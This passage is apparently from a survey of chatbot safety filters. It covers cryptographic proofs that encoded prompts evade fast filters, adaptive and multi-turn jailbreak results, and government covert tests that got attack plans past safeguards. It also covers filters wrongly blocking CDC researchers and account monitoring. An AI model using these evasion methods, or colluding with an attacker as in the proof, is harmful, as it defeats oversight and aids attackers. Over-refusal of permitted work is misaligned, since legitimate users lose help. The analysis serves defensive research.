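They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, where perfect protection is seldom available, and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. The strictest alternative they consider is to allow only inputs and outputs approved in advance, which would turn the chatbot into a large lookup table. *Position* (2024), the conference version, keeps the two main concerns of verifying what an output means and identifying threats made of separate parts.

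### A filter with less time than the model

Ordinary codes look suspicious, so a filter may catch them even if it can't read them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study harmful prompts that look exactly like harmless ones.

In this setting, a developer may train a filter using any data and the model's responses to prompts. The filter has no access to the model's weights, and it must run significantly faster than the model. It must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. The harmless prompts must have many possible wordings.

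The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are locked messages that take a set amount of computing time to open. The maker can lock the message quickly, but anyone else has to carry out a long series of steps to open it. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed such a puzzle in 1996. The revised version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

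The proof relies on the fact that people word harmless requests in many ways, and that their choice of wording is partly random. An attacker can choose wording that looks just as random but encodes instructions that take a long time to decode. The filter doesn't run long enough to decode them, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The model does run long enough, so it decodes the instructions and follows them.

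Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. The same harmful prompts evade every such filter, so replacing one with another does not help.

The 2025 version also considers a model that cooperates with the attacker, using either a shared secret key or a public one. Even a filter with more time than the model then fails, under standard assumptions about encryption. Another result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It draws on watermarking, which hides a mark in text that survives editing, and shows that hidden instructions can survive the same edits.

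The proof for output filters lets the filter read both the prompt and the answer and run for longer than the model, which makes the result look stronger. But it defines harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far longer to compute than either can run. Ball and colleagues describe this measure as the world's judgment of the answer. One of their examples is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

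*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the theorem excludes cases where someone can compute the measure of harm, because the measure would then itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues likewise note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore concerns answers whose harm is very hard to see, so it is more relevant to subtle bad advice than to a plainly written weapon recipe.

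The proof also gives little help to an actual attacker, because the time needed to reveal the harm is exponential in the model's running time, and no user could wait that long. A shorter lock would let the user read the answer, but a filter that ran for the same time could also unlock it. In practice, though, a filter may have only a fraction of a second, while a determined user can spend days unlocking the answer.

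### What the theorems leave open

The result on prompt filters proves that fast filters fail for at least one model. Ball and colleagues designed that model for the proof, with a special mode in which it looks for locked messages and follows them. They admit that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one failure is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on an external filter for a model it doesn't trust. It is weaker against a developer, who needs a filter for only one model and can inspect it.

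They also argue that weaknesses that seem artificial have often led to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. In this case, researchers led by Jaiden Fairoze soon exploited the gap in computing power to get past safeguards on several commercial chatbots, without using "any actual cryptography", as he says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

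The 2026 version concludes that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. This goes well beyond the theorem, which compares the running time of one filter with that of one model and applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. The theorem therefore doesn't cover probes, which read those internals. The model in the proof has to decode the hidden message before it can obey it, so the instructions would exist in readable form somewhere in its computation.

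A developer can also use a filter as capable as the model. If the filter were the same size and processed all of the model's input and output, it would roughly double the computation. Anthropic's production classifiers add about 1%. Sending only the most suspicious 5% of exchanges to the large filter would reduce the extra computation to about 5%, but a well-disguised request would then only have to get past the lightweight check that selects them.

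Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make such a powerful filter trustworthy, and why one wouldn't use it instead of the original model. One answer is that the filter has a narrower job. But matching the model's capability does not by itself make a filter secure. When Guo and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-5-Mini check the first copy's answers, paid attackers still broke some tasks.

None of these theorems shows how hard it is to attack a particular system. Anthropic's exchange classifier had vulnerabilities, as its separate classifiers did, but red-teamers needed much longer to find an attack on it that got the model to answer every question. The extra time gives the developer more opportunity to notice an attacker.

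Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of leading the company to investigate and close the account, independently of the others. Someone who needs ten attempts will finish them unnoticed about 60% of the time, and someone who needs 100 will do so about 0.6% of the time. The figures are invented, and an attacker can open new accounts, but the example shows why a filter that only slows people down can still be useful. The benefit disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the filter.

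### The advantage of moving second

A developer has to choose a filter before knowing how people will attack it. Attackers can then study its responses and change their method, as spammers did with email filters. A fixed list of old attacks can therefore give the wrong impression of which filter is better. The table shows invented attack success rates for two filters:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Best attack |
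|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1% | 1% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Filter B | 10% | 11% | 12% | 11% | 12% |

Filter A has the better average. But anyone who tries all three attacks on it will soon use only the third, and against that person filter B is about twice as good. If S(a, f) is the success rate of attack a against filter f, the developer should choose the f that minimises

max S(a, f), taken over every attack a

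A test on a fixed list of attacks finds the maximum over that list, and the true maximum is at least as high. If the list contains only attacks 1 and 2, filter A looks almost perfect.

The people who test a defence should know how it works and have time to design attacks against it. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system, because details leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

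Adaptive tests have limits too, as Anthropic learned when outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the participants in its bounty programme had missed.

The developer of a hosted filter can update it, so an attack may work only until someone notices it. An update doesn't help if the new filter has the same blind spot, and developers can't update copies of an open-weight filter that other people have already downloaded.

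### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Even if an attack gets past every filter, the disguise may confuse the model so much that its answer is useless. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. The two attacks Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 had suggested that the tax might offer some protection.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it more broadly at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them disguised the text with a code. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a serious attacker would. They defined the loss as

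1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason with maximum effort, lost 7.7%. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1. The table gives the accuracy of both models, averaged over the jailbreaks:

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
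|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biological knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the performance Opus 4.6 lost when jailbroken was on the cloning questions. On the other four sets, it lost only 3.5% on average. The jailbroken model still beat an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets.

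The difference between Haiku and Opus is probably larger than the headline figures show, because multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond. Counting only the points above that, Haiku lost 64% of its score and Opus about 8%.

Better decoding explains much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues examined three models' answers to the GPQA questions and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the task (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Performance tended to fall more on questions that needed more reasoning, perhaps because decoding and solving compete for the same capacity, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

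The study covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages do not describe the attacks that work.

Longer tasks may also be different. In a preliminary test, nine of the jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by 40% on average on biology research tasks that involved tools. When a jailbreak used encoded text, the researchers told the model to keep working in that encoding, but it often went back to plain text, which a monitor could have read. A more skilful attacker might preserve more of the model's ability, but the result is a reason not to apply the 7.7% figure to agents.

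According to Zhu and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 can produce universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers, and the model keeps almost all of its ability on such questions.

Given these results, a developer writing a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to release, can no longer assume that an attack complicated enough to fool the filter will also spoil the answer. Zhu and colleagues advise against discounting the danger of a jailbroken model unless someone has tested that model, jailbreak and kind of task. Without the discount, the safety case depends more on how hard it is to find a working jailbreak and how quickly the company detects one. As models improve, a safety case becomes harder to make, because a model that can read more codes gives attackers more ways around a weaker filter and loses less of its ability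 when they use them.

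## How filtered chatbots performed in tests and in use

Researchers first tested jailbreaks mostly on chat models without filters. They have since repeated the best-known attacks with filters in place, and government testers have attacked the finished services that companies sell. In one study a filter caught nearly every jailbreak, but in another test four leading chatbots all helped investigators plan an attack. Much of the difference comes from which layers of protection each test included and how the testers defined success.

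### Published jailbreaks against six filters

Xin and colleagues collected ten attacks that other researchers had presented as among the best of their time. Some used an automated search to find effective prompts, or a second language model to write and refine them. Others disguised the request or approached it gradually over several turns. The targets were five small open-weight models and two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

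The six filters included OpenAI's moderation classifier, Meta's Llama Guard, and two classifiers trained to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, Prompt Guard and InjecGuard. The fifth filter, GradSafe, pairs a prompt with a compliant reply and examines how training on that pair would change a model's weights. The sixth was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task.

The researchers ran the filters on both the prompts and the answers, except GradSafe, which reads only prompts. GPT-4 judged whether an answer was harmful. An attempt passed a filter if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The results for GPT-4o include these:

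| Class of attack | Drew a harmful answer, no filter | Passed OpenAI's classifier | Passed Llama Guard | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts another model refined | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| Requests disguised as programming tasks | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Requests rewritten and set in another scenario | 76% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

The last three columns show the share of attempts that passed a filter, which can include attempts GPT-4o refused, so they are not attack success rates. The success rate against the model and filter together can't be higher than either this share or the share of harmful answers. For the rewritten requests, Llama Guard therefore reduced the success rate from 76% to at most 3%.

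This distinction undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Xin and colleagues found that more attempts passed the filters when the target was one of Meta's Llama models, which resist jailbreaks fairly well. They inferred that jailbreaks that work on these models are harder to detect. But when they disguised requests to Llama-2 as programming tasks, 81% of the attempts passed OpenAI's classifier and only 19% drew a harmful answer, so at least 62% passed the filter without obtaining anything harmful. The high pass rate may simply reflect how often Llama-2 refused.

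A few of the published figures can't be right. In one row for GPT-4o, OpenAI's classifier flags 76% of the prompts, which leaves at most 24% that could pass, yet 39% of the attempts are listed as passing. The overall pattern doesn't depend on such rows.

Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak technique could be detected by at least one filter, which supports their objection to earlier studies that tested models without filters. The objection is fair for published attacks that nobody has adapted to the filter. But a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which attacks will be used, and the filter that detects the most attacks may be unusable.

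### What the same filters blocked by mistake

Prompt Guard flagged almost every jailbreak prompt in the study. It also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detections mean nothing. The table shows how the six filters handled plain harmful requests and harmless requests on the same topics, and how long they took per conversation:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Time |
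|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 seconds |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 41 seconds |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 seconds |

The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is much more plausible for a reasoning model.

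The harmless requests were chosen to be hard to classify. One asked how bomb technology had evolved, and another asked for a poem about the Holocaust. Ordinary traffic contains few such requests, so a filter that blocks 6% of them would block a far smaller share of all conversations. Still, the mistakes show that filters built from language models can block harmless requests for containing alarming words, much as a word list does.

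The o3 filter was the best at catching jailbreaks, but it blocked one in seven of the harmless requests. It also cost about one cent per conversation, or $9,600 a day for a service with a million daily conversations. Llama Guard was much faster and made fewer mistakes, but it let through almost half of the jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o that another model had refined.

If a developer ran the five filters other than Prompt Guard and blocked whatever any of them flagged, few of the published attacks would get through. The false positive rate on these difficult requests would be between 14%, if o3 wrongly flagged every request that the other filters did, and 43%, if no two filters wrongly flagged the same request.

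### An attacker who takes the filter into account

In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues used a program that repeatedly revises its prompts to attack Mistral-7B, with OpenAI's moderation classifier as an output filter. One version of the program ignored the filter. The other kept revising until an answer was both harmful and able to pass the filter.

| | Attack success rate | Average rounds of revision |
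|---|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% | not reported |
| Filter, program ignores it | 28.4% | 2.0 |
| Filter, program adapts to it | 88.3% | 3.4 |

The filter lowered the success rate by 69 percentage points against the program that ignored it, but by only 9 points against the one that adapted. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder even for attackers who try to evade them. These numbers support only a weak version of that claim, since about one and a half extra rounds of automated revision is little extra work.

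Mistral-7B resists jailbreaks poorly and OpenAI designed the classifier for general moderation, so a system built to stop a narrow class of dangerous requests should do better. But the test shows that a low success rate on fixed prompts can be very weak evidence that a system resists jailbreaks, even when the prompts come from the same attacking program.

### Finding the layer that failed

Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually sees only the reply and can't tell which layer of protection produced a refusal. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to infer this. They divided a chatbot's protections into four checkpoints, one each for the wording of the prompt, the intent of the prompt, the wording of the answer and the intent of the answer. They then sent GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a total of 3,312 separate messages, each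 designed to test one checkpoint. The checks on answers failed most often, and the check on the wording of prompts failed least often.

The overall success rate was 22.6% when each reply counted as either a success or a failure, and 52.7% with partial credit for replies that revealed some of the harmful information. For example, if two of ten replies are complete harmful answers and six give away half of what the user wanted, the success rate is 20% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Partial answers matter more when a question has a long technical answer, because the user can ask again about whatever is missing.

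Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not a claim about how these services work internally. Safety training affects how a model treats both the request and its own answer, so a message aimed at the check on answers may succeed because the model's trained refusal failed, and the service may have no separate output filter.

Figures from Xin and colleagues provide some independent evidence that answers are hard to check. When attackers approached the harmful request over several turns, 43% of the attempts on GPT-4o produced a harmful answer. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the prompts but only 11% of all answers, so it recognised at most about a quarter of the harmful ones. Xin and colleagues write that the final output of such conversations remains detectable, but in this case Llama Guard detected most of the attempts from their prompts.

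### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests AI systems before and after release, often with their developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks. They count one as successful if it reliably gets a model to give forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. This standard is stricter than requiring a single on-topic answer.

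The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried. The time they needed varied widely:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | over 40 |
| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
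| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The report's own chart labels the last three differences as tenfold, but the times printed beside them give the ratios in the table.

The 40-fold increase, the best-known of these figures, compares only two models, and only on requests about biological misuse. For the older model, an expert found a jailbreak that was already public, and the model complied with 98% of the requests. Experts had to invent a jailbreak for the newer model, which then complied with 89%. The increase therefore depends heavily on whether a public jailbreak happened to work. The improvement is still useful, because far fewer people can invent a jailbreak than can copy one. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven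 hours.

The Institute links the progress to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's training on written policies, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Companies have mostly applied these measures to biology, but even there coverage was uneven, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

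In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) uses this unevenness to explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. A company may report that its new model resisted every attempt to obtain biological weapons information. Within hours, users may post offensive or violent text that they got from the same model. Both accounts can be accurate, because the company protected the model much better against requests for weapons information.

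Davies calls the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who the testers are, what they already know and which layers are switched on. When the Institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI turned off some protections and its enforcement against accounts so that the testers could examine the other parts. The testers also used what they had learned about the system's design. An outsider would know less and could lose their account midway, so they would probably take longer to find the same jailbreak. But a determined group could spend far more than seven hours.

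Seven hours of expert work is not much protection against such a group, and the Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can give governments and researchers time to prepare before dangerous abilities become available without filters. That will eventually happen, because the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones and the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling.

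### More capable models were only slightly harder to break

The Institute found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.097) between models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and their resistance to attacks in a public competition it had organised with the security company Gray Swan. This gives little support to the idea that more capable models resist jailbreaks better without extra filters because they are better at recognising what a user is trying to do.

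A straight-line relationship with science scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). More capable models tended to resist slightly better, as Davies points out, but the tendency was far too small to explain an increase from ten minutes to seven hours. He attributes the large improvements to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training.

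The competition tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, in many situations. Its attacks differed from those experts used to get biological information from chatbots, so 0.097 does not measure how filtered chatbots improve. The comparison within a single model is better evidence for the same conclusion. Experts needed 30 times longer to break the model on biology than on other subjects, even though it is equally capable whichever question it receives.

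### Covert tests of four chatbots

The UK Institute's testers are specialists who cooperate with the companies. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, tested what a customer with less expertise could do. Its investigators tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used chatbots at the time. They used ordinary accounts and did not identify themselves, so they faced whatever refusals, filters and account monitoring the companies applied to other customers.

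GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots tested produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators' requests triggered safeguards in every test, but the investigators always got past them with common techniques.

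*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts drawn from published research. These failed on all four chatbots, and the investigators then improvised based on the replies. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours if a chatbot had not produced anything potentially feasible.

GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the chatbot had supplied. Its investigators consulted experts and visited some of the places in the plans, but they did not build a weapon or try every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they also found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong places. Such a mistake would not necessarily stop someone who checked the plan first.

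The tests don't show which chatbot is safest, because each chatbot was tested only once, in a single scenario, and GAO did not reveal which company's product gave which result. Four successes in four tests are still some evidence of how often persistent users succeed. If such attempts succeeded only half the time, all four would succeed about 6% of the time.

How much the chatbots helped the investigators do beyond what they could have done without them is harder to determine. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours, when this might otherwise take weeks or months. A comparison with a group doing the same task using only a search engine would give a firmer estimate of the time saved.

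The companies mostly replied that they were continuing to improve their products. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each new model. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. This is a fair point, since several months passed between the tests and the report, but only repeating the tests on the newer models would show whether they do better.

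Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI risks after she becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027.

### Three substandard answers in 325

In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. This seems to contradict GAO's result because OpenAI counted individual responses, while GAO counted the whole exchange as one successful attempt.

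Both results can be correct, because OpenAI counted individual answers, while GAO assessed what a person could do with all the answers together. A jailbreak can succeed over a conversation in at least two ways even when nearly every answer passes.

The three substandard answers may have contained the information that was hardest to get. If so, the other 322 hardly matter, because the investigators needed each piece only once.

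Alternatively, most of the plan may have come from answers that were acceptable on their own. In a harmless example, a user asks when a restaurant opens, how to make a chocolate cake for twelve, and which games six-year-olds enjoy. None of the answers mentions a birthday party, but anyone who reads all three can see that the user is planning one. Glukhov and colleagues had described this problem as a forbidden whole made from permitted parts. Even a careful reviewer can't detect it by reading one answer at a time.

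A failure rate per answer can also make a chatbot look safer when an attacker is more persistent. Suppose one user gets three harmful answers in 30 responses, a failure rate of 10%. A second user gets the same 30 responses plus 295 refusals, which lowers the rate to 3 in 325, or 0.9%. The second user spent more time, but both users got the same harmful information.

For a test of this kind, it makes more sense to collect everything the user obtained and have an expert judge what it would let the user do. A filter can do something similar by reading the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. That takes more computation as the conversation grows, and it doesn't help if the user spreads the questions over several conversations.

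### Attacks within five turns

The technology company Cisco also tested how 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI respond when a user approaches a forbidden subject gradually. Within five turns, its researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarises the results, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal.

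The article's conclusion that five turns are enough to break the guardrails fits the weakest model, but 92% of the attempts on the strongest one failed. Attack success rates differed elevenfold between models that were all on the market, which suggests that much of the weakness was avoidable.

Even an 8% success rate is high if the user can try again, since at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 57% of the time. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

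The article does not specify how Cisco graded the answers or which filters were active. General facts about a disease and working instructions for spreading it are both information about biological weapons, but only the instructions would count as a success under the UK Institute's rule. A company may also run different filters on its consumer chatbot than on the version it sells to developers. The 8% and 88% are therefore best used to compare the models in Cisco's test with one another.

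### Researchers whom the filters blocked

A developer could reduce all these attack success rates by blocking more requests, but this can also block legitimate work. The Next Web reports that during an outbreak of hantavirus, a virus that people usually catch from rodents, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens. The researchers needed answers quickly to protect the public. An attack success rate would not record this harm, because it counts only attacks that get past the filter.

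An average false positive rate hides such cases, because a filter for biology makes most of its mistakes on biologists. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of all harmless exchanges but 5% of those about dangerous pathogens. Someone who asks 200 ordinary questions a week will be blocked about once every ten weeks. A virologist who asks 200 questions a week about pathogens will be blocked ten times a week, and will probably stop using the chatbot for work.

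Programmers have had similar trouble, for example with the stricter cybersecurity classifier on Claude Fable 5. People who test software for weaknesses are especially likely to be affected, because their requests can be identical to an attacker's.

Making the filter less sensitive for everyone would help attackers as well as these users. With trusted access, the company instead checks who a customer is before giving them a less restricted service. Anthropic, for example, lets organisations apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5.2.

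Trusted access lets the company use information that neither the model nor the filter can get from a conversation. Anyone in a chat can claim to be a virologist, which is the weakness that Anthropic's reply to GAO concerned. With an application process, the company can ask applicants for evidence, such as a contract with a laboratory or confirmation from an employer. This doesn't remove the conflict between safety and usefulness, which The Next Web calls unsolvable, arguing that a model that helps scientists also helps everyone else. But that argument holds only if everyone gets the same service.

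The approach has its own drawbacks. Checking applications takes time, and an outbreak may be over before a new applicant gets approval. Large institutions can document their work more easily than independent researchers or small laboratories in poorer countries. An approved account also becomes worth stealing, and an approved employee can misuse it, so the company still needs to monitor these customers even if it blocks fewer of their requests.

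Sending a flagged user to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable, doesn't require the user to apply for anything. But it does little to help a specialist, who may be using the stronger model because the weaker one can't do the job.

### Monitoring and suspending accounts

Companies can also act against a user after the conversation. Input and output filters have to work within seconds, often from a single exchange. A review of the account can take hours and cover everything the user has asked, so the company can use a slower, more capable model or a person. OpenAI enforces its rules by blocking outputs and using automated and human review, according to ITPro. The company can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

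This layer can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single answer. A reviewer who sees 300 refusals followed by a few detailed answers will recognise a persistent attacker, even if the output filter passed each of those answers. The reviewer can also use the history to clear an innocent user, such as a toxicologist whose questions all fit an ordinary research project.

The main weakness of account review is timing, because a review that takes a day can't interrupt an attack that takes less than 12 hours. Brinsa recounts that one company suspended GAO's covert account, but only after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. In all three cases, the investigators already had the plan.

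Suspending an account after the chatbot has answered can still be useful. The user may need more help when a step in their plan fails, and can no longer ask from that account. The company can also alert the police if the threat seems serious, and add the conversation to the training data for its filters. How much this protects the public depends on how long the user needs to cause harm after getting the answer, so it should help more against a weapon that takes months to develop than against an attack someone could carry out the same day.

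The Next Web reports that after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. Through its monitoring, OpenAI evidently found users whom its refusals and filters had failed to stop. It is unclear how many of them intended harm, since novelists, students and worried parents also ask about poisons. The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many dangerous users the company missed.

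A banned user can open another account with a new email address. Companies can make this harder by checking phone numbers or payment details, or by requiring identification for the most capable models. GAO's investigators started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits, so a tester who needs many attempts may leave a payment record. Stricter checks also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and any monitoring means a company may read conversations that users consider private.

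Enforcement is harder when another business builds a product on the model. The developer may see one account carrying messages from thousands of people. Closing it would cut off all of them, so the developer has to ask the business to identify and remove the person responsible.
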